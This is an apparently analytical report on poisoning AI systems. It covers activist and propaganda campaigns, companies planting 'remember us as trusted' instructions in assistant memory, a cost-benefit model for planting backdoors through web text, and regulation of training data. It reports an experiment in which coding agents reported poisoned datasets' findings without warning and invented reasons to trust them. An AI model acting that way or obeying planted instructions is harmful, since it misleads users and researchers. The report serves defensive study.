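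Human review works best when the reviewer reaches a conclusion before seeing the model's answer, but this takes up most of the time the model was meant to save. Even then, a subtle attack could be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiologists on expert panels disagree on 3% to 5% of cases, so a poisoned model that misread one extra scan in a hundred might not stand out.

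## Who poisons AI systems and what they gain

Activists, propagandists and marketers have tried to change the answers AI systems give. Most observed effects came from pages a chatbot looked up, which is retrieval poisoning. Some companies have instead targeted an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. Clear effects on training are much rarer, although journalists tend to call all these attempts model poisoning.

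### Activists

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began giving website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted training data, which Futurism, drawing on a report in The Register, describes as computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies. Neither Futurism nor Red Hot Cyber reports an effect on any model. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 archived documents from a service of this kind.

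Poison Fountain's organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to the human species and want to damage it. They argue that regulation alone won't be enough because the technology has already spread around the world. They were also encouraged by Anthropic's finding that a small number of documents can poison a model, but that finding doesn't really support their plan. It concerned a backdoor, whereas the organisers seem to want models to write worse code for everybody. That kind of damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, and a few hundred buggy files would be negligible next to the enormous quantity of real code, much of which already has bugs. The project might still cost developers money by making them filter their data more carefully.

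A second group of activists meets on Reddit in r/poisonai, a community that also began in January 2026. It has 45,000 members, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Members post absurd falsehoods as if they were news, such as a government ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a soup. In June, after members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users the false claim that he had died of it on June 7.

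The OECD's AI incident database entry *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open how the story got in. The timing strongly suggests retrieval, because the entry appeared 18 days after the date of the invented death, and a developer would normally need months to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. The false answer also seems to have disappeared fairly easily, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

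According to Tom's Guide, the community aims to show how readily models present false information as fact. The rabies story did that without changing any model's weights. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire. That rule is sensible for human readers, but software that summarises a page for someone else may not detect the satire.

One person can do the same. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page about being a champion hot-dog eater. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Although the title refers to training data, this too was almost certainly retrieval poisoning, because no developer trains and releases a model in a day.

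### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. DFRLab later measured the network's growing presence in Common Crawl. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network produces no original material and copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) count 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

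Hardly anybody seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This low readership is a large part of the case that the network is writing for machines, which researchers call "LLM grooming". Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His speech shows that people in pro-Russian propaganda circles have thought of influencing AI this way, though it doesn't prove that the network's operators intended to.

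NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, says that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions and chose obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. It also says that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Such miscounting is unlikely to explain all of the 33.5%, since the audit counted debunkings separately.

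In the reply's own test, in April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both, but about a third of the other answers citing a Pravda site presented it as one side of a dispute, which makes it look more credible than it is.

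All 34 citations appeared in answers to the ten narrowest questions, which concerned details that mainstream news had not covered. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained one. The researchers conclude that the citations resulted from "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce, and that foreign manipulation played little part. If grooming had worked, they argue, the chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions.

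The evidence for data voids is good, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone trying to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that few others have written about, just as a medical attacker would do best with an obscure drug. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many of these gaps, whether or not it targets them. Lawfare takes the more plausible view that some falsehoods enter search results by accident and others through deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

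Southern (2026) reports a more recent experiment in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but similar posts on other topics mostly had no effect. This supports the importance of data voids, since no accurate page about an invented concept exists.

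The Pravda audits mostly measured retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez write of the network infiltrating "retrieved data", and a chatbot that links to a page has presumably just looked it up. Neither audit reports a test with web search switched off, which would have been the obvious way to look for an effect on training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers, as a precaution, remove Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions before training.

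### State media that reaches training data anyway

The best evidence that a government's text changes models through training comes from a study of propaganda written for people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

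To test the effect of such text, the researchers pretrained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models, whose training data they could not see. In a blind comparison, human judges rated the answer to a Chinese question as more favourable to the government than the answer to the same question in English 75.3% of the time.

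None of these results is conclusive on its own, as Waight and colleagues admit, because Chinese speakers might simply write more favourably about China. Together they are strong evidence that state media has already affected commercial models. But this isn't strictly data poisoning, because the researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. The worry is that governments will now do it on purpose, at little extra cost because they already pay for the articles.

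Blocking known propaganda sites would not solve this, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites. The problem is probably worst in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

A government gains from propaganda if many people come to see that government slightly more favourably. Poisoning for this purpose doesn't need a trigger, a particular victim or even a very reliable effect.

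### Companies promoting themselves

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In 60 days of examining links in email, its researchers collected 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including firms in health and finance and one security vendor.

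These companies were targeting the assistant's memory. A successful attempt affects one user's assistant, and that user can delete the entry in the settings, though most people wouldn't think to look. Microsoft imagines a finance director who clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant which supplier to choose for a large contract. The 50 requests were attempts, however, and Microsoft says their success varied between assistants and over time. It also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours in its own Copilot.

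Other companies plant text where chatbots will find it. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a Reddit community about biohacking banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy because sellers were flooding it to influence chatbots' answers. The community's members would have been reading medical claims disguised as personal experience. A researcher interviewed in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* said that very short comments can be enough to sway AI search tools. Such posts affect what these tools retrieve, although they could end up in training data too.

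Companies try to influence AI answers to increase sales. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what the Reddit activists do is much the same as what brands do when they try to get into AI answers. He has a point about the methods. The main difference is that the companies don't want anyone to notice.

### Criminals and spies

These studies and news reports contain no confirmed case of anyone using text on the web to plant a backdoor in a model that customers use.

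Criminals may have poisoned AI systems without the public learning of it. A bank that lost data through a backdoor might blame a stolen password, and a developer that discovered a backdoor would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Propaganda and advertising are visible by design, so any list of known campaigns will overrepresent them. Still, other crimes pay better, which has given criminals a good reason to leave training data alone.

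### When an attack pays

For a criminal, planting a backdoor through the web makes sense only if

P(included) × P(learned) × P(survives) × P(used) × P(triggered) × gain − cost − expected punishment

comes to more than the best alternative. The five probabilities are the chances that enough poisoned documents reach the training data, that the model learns the behaviour, that the behaviour survives post-training, that the target uses this model, and that the trigger appears there. Each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded. Expected punishment is the chance of a conviction multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid the sentence.

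Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the five steps has a 30% chance of working and that success is worth $1 million. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the attempt is worth about $2,400 before costs. At 60% per step it is worth about $78,000, and at 10% it is worth $10. The estimate depends heavily on these probabilities, and nobody has measured all five for a real target.

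Writing the 100 million tokens that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command in an agent would cost about $330 at the price Alber and colleagues paid for their medical articles. Posting the text would be more expensive, because placing that much in comments would take 12.6 million attempts. If each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be $12,600, five times the expected gain.

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can skip some of the steps. A propagandist needs the text to be included, learned and retained, but can target any user and doesn't need a trigger to appear. If each step has a 30% chance of success, the propagandist has a 2.7% chance overall, eleven times the thief's. A government can also benefit from shifting opinion slightly, whereas a command is useless to a thief if one character of the address is wrong. Activists who mainly want publicity may need only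 a news story about their attempt.

An attacker can expect to gain more from poisoning a model that many banks share. Suppose 50 banks might use the model, each worth $1 million to the attacker, with the same 30% chance of using it and 30% chance of meeting the trigger. The expected gain rises to about $120,000 (50 × $2,430), and the attacker still pays for only one poisoning campaign. More than 97% of the time, the backdoor never reaches a finished model and the attacker gets nothing. When it does, an average of four or five banks are exposed at once. The actual expected gain would be somewhat lower, because the first theft traced to the model would warn the other banks.

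### What a backdoor in a bank or hospital would be worth

The value of a backdoor depends on what the model is allowed to do. If a trigger makes a bank's customer chatbot answer a forbidden question, the person who typed the trigger gets text they could probably have found elsewhere, and the bank is embarrassed. A trigger that makes an agent send out the files it can read is worth far more if those files are valuable.

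For most crimes, though, a backdoor only gets the attacker in. An extortion gang inside a hospital's computers still has to find the important systems, lock or copy the files, and negotiate. If the gang could get into the same hospital another way for $5,000, the backdoor saves it $5,000, however large the ransom. The $1 million in the illustration is therefore a generous estimate for nearly all targets, because they have other weaknesses.

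A gang could also try to extort money from the developer by claiming to have poisoned its model and demanding payment for the details. Anyone can make that claim, so the developer would want proof. But demonstrating a backdoor would show the developer what to fix, so the gang would need to have planted several and be able to prove that the others exist without revealing them.

Fraud looks harder because an attacker who wants to move money has to know which accounts, approvals and payment software the bank uses, and a fixed command written a year earlier can't easily adapt to them. An employee or a supplier would know these things, as would a gang that tests a card-fraud model with its own payments. The gang also doesn't need to get text past a crawler.

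Stolen medical records suit a slow attack better than stolen card numbers do. A bank can cancel a card number, but a patient can't change a diagnosis or a date of birth, so medical records keep their value to blackmailers and identity thieves for years.

Data poisoning is best suited to espionage. A spy agency may want to target one particular hospital or bank, doesn't need to make money from the attack, and can wait. A trigger like the company file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment would let it choose its victim. It could also attempt many such operations and accept that most will fail. But recruiting someone at the developer who can edit the data after filtering might be more reliable.

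TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that systems used by hospitals and banks are more attractive targets than big commercial chatbots, because they often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. It gives no supporting data. The argument applies to insiders and anyone whose messages or payments enter the firm's records, but less to people who can only publish web pages.

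### Quicker ways to get the same result

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get a password or persuade someone to run a program. It takes about two steps, since an employee has to respond and that employee's account has to be useful. If each step has a 30% chance of success, the attack has a 9% chance, and the expected value of the $1 million prize is $90,000. The attacker can also learn something from a failed message and send another the same afternoon.

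Prompt injection can work just as quickly, since the agent only has to read and follow the instruction. Retrieval poisoning can too, but it usually produces bad advice, which is harder to turn into money than a stolen password. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | When the attacker learns whether it worked | How the target ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Hours or days | Resets the password and checks the computer |
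| Prompt injection | Minutes to weeks, once an agent reads the text | Removes the text or blocks the action |
| Retrieval poisoning | A day to a few weeks | Removes the document |
| Backdoor planted through web text | Months or years | Retrains or replaces the model |

A backdoor's advantage, shown in the last column, is that it is the hardest of the four to remove. That might appeal to an attacker whose target has good email security and doesn't let its agents read anything from outside.

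Retrieval poisoning already works well for an attacker who wants to spread a false conclusion. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, start from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which decided in the 1960s to create doubt about whether smoking causes lung cancer. Campaigns like that needed ghostwriters and willing academics. The researchers asked whether a company could now upload an altered copy of a public dataset and leave honest scientists' AI agents to find it and draw the false conclusion.

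The researchers tested this on five subjects, including hiring discrimination, police traffic stops and the safety of driverless cars. For each subject they made two false datasets, one contradicting the real finding and one exaggerating it, and uploaded them one at a time, each with a misleading description. They then gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) research tasks that never mentioned a dataset. They kept the false data in private storage so that nobody else would come across it, and made that storage look public to the agents.

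Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the false dataset 84.2% of the time. In 49.6% of runs, they reported its findings or conclusions without warning. They flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest mistake. Which way the data was false made no significant difference. Some agents invented reasons to trust it, such as a pre-registration that did not exist, and some criticised the genuine dataset, repeating criticisms from the false one's description.

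The attack's full success rate ranged from 31.3% against Codex to 62.0% against Gemini. Asking the agents for a more critical analysis reduced the share of poisoned conclusions from 61.3% to 26.7%, partly because they downloaded the false data less often, but it did not make them better at recognising that data.

Checking the datasets helped much more. The researchers had the agents look for papers that used each dataset, examine its popularity, run simple statistics, compare it with related data and consider whether someone had tampered with it. In 150 runs with these checks, no false conclusion appeared without a warning, although the false data still had some effect in 8.7% of runs. The agents also wrongly advised against genuine datasets three times. The comparison with related data best predicted whether an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk, so this "provenance audit" depended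 heavily on the data's contents as well as its origin.

Gyevnár and colleagues describe the attack as so far unobserved. A real attacker would have to get the dataset noticed among many others, whereas the agents in the experiment had instructions to search first with a tool that the researchers had built and that could find the false data. The experiment also used socially contested topics, and an agent may have firmer expectations about, say, the effects of a common drug. Even so, the result is far better for an attacker than anything that training on web text has produced at a similar cost. A bank whose analysts let agents fetch outside data on house prices or defaults already has reason to worry about it.

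### Delay, blame and the law

In the year or more between publishing the text and using the backdoor, the bank may change supplier or the developer may stop using the source. If the backdoor fetches a program from an attacker's address, the attacker also has to keep control of that address the whole time. Anyone who takes over the address after the lease lapses can use the backdoor, and a security company could do so to find the victims.

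Web text also leaves evidence, such as dated copies in archives and the address in a planted command, but a username or rented domain may not lead to a person. Promotion is easier to trace because it names the company that benefits, which is how Microsoft could count 31 such companies. The named company may not be responsible, though, because a rival could plant crude promotion to discredit it.

Theft, fraud and extortion are crimes however the attacker got in, but it is less certain whether the poisoning itself is a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly transmitting code or information to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. Prosecutors could make a straightforward case against someone who planted a command meant to run on a bank's machines, but would have more trouble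 with someone who put buggy code on their own website and had it copied by a company's crawler. Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises a similar question, because the offence requires an unauthorised act in relation to a computer.

Stated intent would matter in such a case, and Poison Fountain's organisers have announced theirs. If they do work for AI companies, they may have more to fear from their employers than from prosecutors, and the one who spoke to The Register did so anonymously. The Reddit community can plead satire as a defence. Government propagandists working in their own countries have little to fear from foreign courts, although EU sanctions give developers and websites a reason to avoid their material.

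CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls companies' practice of planting promotional text in an assistant's memory "currently legal", but this is a journalist's description, not a court ruling. Laws against misleading advertising might well cover a hidden instruction to recommend a health service or a financial product, and a regulator could easily identify the advertiser.

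## What regulators already require of training data

Criminal law mostly deals with attackers after they have done damage, but many regulators already require the companies that train and use models to look after their data. Most of these rules have other purposes, such as helping authors enforce their copyright, protecting personal information or preventing discrimination, but they can produce records that would help after a poisoning attack. Of the binding laws covered here, only the EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, and that part will not apply until December 2027.

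### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act applies its strictest data rules to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, software that prices life and health insurance, and many medical devices. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt, so a bank's card-fraud model would probably fall outside these rules. Most duties fall on the system's provider, the company that develops it and sells or uses it under its own name.

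Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the main rules for data. Providers must manage where their data comes from and how they collect, label and clean it. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

The article does not mention tampering, and data without errors can still be poisoned. Fake information about vaccines contains errors, so a careful provider might remove it. But when a gang makes payments with its own cards to mislead a bank's model, the payments are real and the bank labels them correctly by its own rules.

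Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (European Commission, *Article 15*). The same paragraph covers model poisoning, which here means tampering with a ready-made component such as a downloaded model. It does not specify a particular test or record. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

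European standards bodies are late in supplying the technical detail. Partly for that reason, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The standards are due by the end of 2027, so lenders may get them only weeks before the rules take effect, or weeks after.

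The rules apply to a system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore introduce a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and, unless it significantly changed the design, never have to show how it guards against poisoning.

Providers of credit-scoring systems will mostly assess their own compliance. National authorities can check afterwards, and the Act entitles them to see the training data, which gives them much more access than any customer has.

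### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to keep a technical file on each model and give it to regulators on request. The file must cover the type and provenance of the data and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, according to a reprint of the requirements by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. This is the fullest provenance record that any binding law covered here requires for a large language model. But the file describes the dataset in general terms and does not have to list every page.

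Companies that build the model into their own AI systems are entitled to a shorter version. The European Commission says it must include the type and provenance of the data and how the data was curated, but the developer can protect its trade secrets. A bank that builds a loan assistant on a rented model would qualify, but a hospital that buys a finished chatbot would not, because the information goes to the chatbot's maker.

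Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from both requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A firm that downloads a smaller open model to fine-tune may therefore have no right to information about the pretraining data, even though it controls every weight.

Article 55, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of systemic-risk models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised access and the securing of datasets, but not poisoning. These measures should make it harder for an intruder to alter a stored dataset, but they would do little to stop an attacker who publishes a poisoned web page and waits for a crawler to collect it. Developers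 must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include poisoning if its consequences were serious enough.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, and refusing to give it information is punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

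### Summaries for copyright holders

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must also publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The developer must identify its crawlers and the period in which they collected data, list the large public datasets it used, and name the top 10% of the domains it crawled. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

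Such a list might help someone investigating a poisoned website. The gardener's site with 300 pages about vegetables could well be on it, because the average domain in Common Crawl's June 2026 archive supplied only about 60 pages. But the list would show only that the crawler had visited the site, not which pages survived the filters. It also wouldn't reveal an attacker who left 250 comments on other people's blogs.

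Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026 after an exhaustive search, none of them from a major developer. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that even published summaries were very difficult to find. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, has since found 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* criticises vague and incomplete entries. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

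California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since 2022. The summary covers the sources or owners of the data, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. It must also say whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. The law does not mention poisoning, set a penalty of its own or assign any agency to check the summaries.

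The Californian law applies to systems for "members of the public", a phrase that excludes a hospital's medical staff. A company that makes a diagnostic assistant only for hospital doctors could therefore publish nothing, although doctors have at least as much reason as the public to know what the model was trained on.

Privacy law incidentally covers tampering with personal data in training sets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation counts the unlawful alteration of personal data as a data breach if it results from a failure of security. If an intruder changed patients' records in a hospital's training data, the hospital would normally have to report it to the data protection authority. The regulation would not require a report about 2,000 fake articles on vaccines, because they contain no personal data.

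### China's sampling tests

China has rules that specify how to test training data. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services to use data from lawful sources and to improve its accuracy and diversity. A technical document issued in 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

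The 2024 document requires a provider to check each source before and after collecting from it. The provider must not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". People then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the complete training data, and at least 96% of them must pass. Software checks a larger sample of at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass. The provider must also keep a licence for open datasets, a contract for purchased data and collection records for data it gathered itself.

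The standard is formally voluntary, but the authorities use it when they review a chatbot before its public launch, so a company that wants approval must in practice follow it. The tests mainly concern politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The collection records would help trace a poisoned source, but a sampling test that allows 4% bad material is a poor way to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

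### Guidance written with attackers in mind

Security agencies have given much more specific advice about poisoning than lawmakers have. In May 2025, ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Britain and New Zealand recommended a provenance database that records each change as a new entry and never overwrites an old one, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the data's history. They also advised that whoever changes a dataset should digitally sign the new version, and that developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

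The agencies also advise customers to consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or model, stating that it is free from "known compromised data". This would be easy to include in a contract, but it protects the customer only if the supplier has searched for poisoned data, because a supplier that never looked could honestly sign the certificate.

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, warns that developers may discover poisoned web pages in their data only after training, if at all. It therefore says developers should record where they obtained public training data, including the address of each scraped page and the date and time they collected it.

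The code also covers organisations that run AI systems. If a bank chooses a poorly documented model, it should be able to justify the choice in writing. Developers should publish integrity hashes for the model components they release.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the British code into an international standard. Neither the code nor the standard is compulsory, and the May 2025 guidance has no legal force. A regulator or a large customer could still write them into a contract or treat them as evidence of good practice.

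### Banks and insurers

Financial supervisors have mostly applied older rules to AI. *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules in China, the EU, Singapore, Britain and the United States for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It found that supervisors rely mainly on rules about data management, model risk (the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model) and outsourcing. Much of this guidance lets each firm decide how to meet a general principle.

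The American guidance on model risk, as it stood in March 2026, expected banks to show that their data suited the model's purpose and to assess the quality of external data. Separate guidance from 2023 stresses that outsourcing does not reduce a bank's responsibility. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider the extra uncertainty in unconventional data when deciding how thoroughly to test a model. The European Central Bank includes traceability among the standards for data in banks' internal credit-risk models.

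The Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed guidelines specifically for AI that would have firms assess whether data is accurate, complete and recent, and watch for anomalies. The guidelines were still under consultation when Crisanto and colleagues published their survey in March 2026. China already requires banks and insurers to verify that external data comes from authentic and lawful sources, which is closer to a provenance rule than the American or British examples.

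Following these rules could help firms catch some poisoning, even where the rules don't mention it. A bank that monitors its fraud data for anomalies might notice 1,500 similar payments from new cards. But the rules mainly address poor-quality data, and a supervisor who asks the usual questions about completeness and bias might not detect poisoned data that an attacker has made look normal.

Supervisors do know about deliberate attacks. In a 2020 report, the European Banking Authority described poisoning attacks and advised banks to follow research on the attacks and on defences against them. Crisanto and colleagues also list poisoning among the threats that several authorities have begun to prioritise. Singapore's 2024 paper on the cyber risks of generative AI recommends staff training, simulated attacks and limits on the confidential information that employees type into chatbots. Those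 limits are a sensible way to keep confidential data inside the bank, but they do little to protect the data that trained the chatbot.

Many banks cannot fully trace their own data. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data, and the largest banks were supposed to comply by 2016. When the committee assessed 31 of them for a 2023 report, only two fully complied with every principle. Incomplete records of data provenance were among the reasons for slow progress. The principles cover risk reports, not AI training, but a bank that cannot trace the figures in its own accounts will probably also struggle to trace its training data.

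### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-based medical devices before their makers can sell them. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what makers should submit. The draft lists data poisoning as a security threat and gives the example of someone inserting false or altered data to affect a diagnosis. Under the draft, makers should also describe where they got the data, how they processed and labelled it, and how well it represents the patients who will use the device. Such guidance is not binding, even when final.

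The FDA has firmer powers over cybersecurity. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of connected devices to plan for newly discovered weaknesses and supply a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components. The list can help a hospital find every device that contains a faulty component, but the law does not require it to include training data. If a public collection of X-rays turned out to be poisoned, the hospital could not use the list to find the devices trained on it.

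FDA review also depends on what a company sells its software to do. A program sold to detect pneumonia in X-rays is a medical device, but a general chatbot that a doctor consults usually isn't. The chatbot is also more likely to have been trained on data from the open web.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who it applies to | Mentions poisoning? | Record required or recommended | Who checks | Status |
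|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Origin and preparation of data | Providers, approved assessors for some products, national authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | None specified | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | No | Technical file and public summary | AI Office | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
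| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models | No | None specific to training data | AI Office | In force |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | No | Public summary | No agency named | In force |
| China's measures and standard | Providers of public generative AI services | Tests mainly target illegal content | Licences, contracts and collection records | Providers, then the authorities | In force; standard formally voluntary |
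| Joint guidance of May 2025 | Organisations that use AI, and their suppliers | Yes | Signed history of the data | Nobody | Voluntary |
| British code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators | Yes | Address and date of scraped pages | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Voluntary |
| Bank model-risk and outsourcing rules | Banks, and insurers in some countries | Rarely | Quality and suitability of data | Financial supervisors | In use in March 2026; partly non-binding |
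| FDA guidance on AI devices | Device makers | Yes | Source and processing of data | FDA reviewers | Published as a draft in 2025; not binding |
| US law on device cybersecurity | Makers of connected devices | No | List of software components | FDA | In force |

The rules that mention poisoning are mostly voluntary or not yet in force. The binding rules on training data mostly require summaries of that data. These are detailed enough for a novelist to learn that a developer used a collection of pirated books, but too general to help find a poisoned page.

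### Duties about data that deployers cannot inspect

A bank remains responsible for a model it gets from a supplier. Crisanto and colleagues report that supervisors expect contracts to require suppliers to be open about who owns the data, whether it is suitable and how they control bias. But banks typically rely on models from large technology companies, which limits what they can learn about the training data. The developers may withhold details because these are trade secrets or could help someone copy or misuse the model. A bank can therefore have a duty to understand training data that its supplier won't disclose.

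Data protection law can create the same problem. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has stated that if inaccurate training data leads to inaccurate outputs that affect people, both the developer and the deployer are likely to be breaking the rules on accuracy. A hospital that uses such a model could be at fault for errors in data it never saw, although it chose the model and decided how to use it.

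The AI Act places lighter duties on deployers than on providers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer will have to ensure that its input data is relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls that data, but will not be responsible for the training data. However, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on a rented model becomes the provider and will have to meet Articles 10 and 15. Article 10 does not explain how far its requirements apply to the trillions of tokens on which someone else trained the model.

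The Act gives such a bank some help. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the July 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines. A supplier that wants to sell to European banks will therefore have to offer something, but this may be only a description of its data, and a small bank is in a weak position to demand more from a company with thousands of other customers.

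Regulators can reasonably hold a bank responsible for what it lets a model do, because the bank can restrict the model's access to accounts and check its decisions. Making the bank vouch for the pretraining data is much less useful. The bank can only pass on the supplier's assurances, so a supervisor who reads the bank's file learns only what the supplier chose to disclose.

Suppose that in 2028 a researcher finds several hundred poisoned pages on an obscure website, and a bank wants to know whether its credit-scoring system learned from them. The public summary might list the site's domain. The information the bank received as the system's provider would probably describe the source as "web crawl". The AI Office could ask for the technical file, but that need not list individual pages either, and the office would have to keep any trade secrets in it confidential. If the developer had followed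 the British code, it could look up the addresses and dates and answer the bank the same day, but none of the binding rules clearly requires it to have kept those records.

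## What provenance records and audits can detect

Even if the developer had recorded every address, the bank would have to trust that nobody had since altered the records or the training data. Hashes, signatures and related tools can provide some of that assurance. They expose changes made after a developer collected the data, including many kinds of tampering by insiders and intruders. But they don't detect a poisoned page that an attacker published for a crawler to collect, because the attacker doesn't need to change the data afterwards.

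### Hashes and signed records

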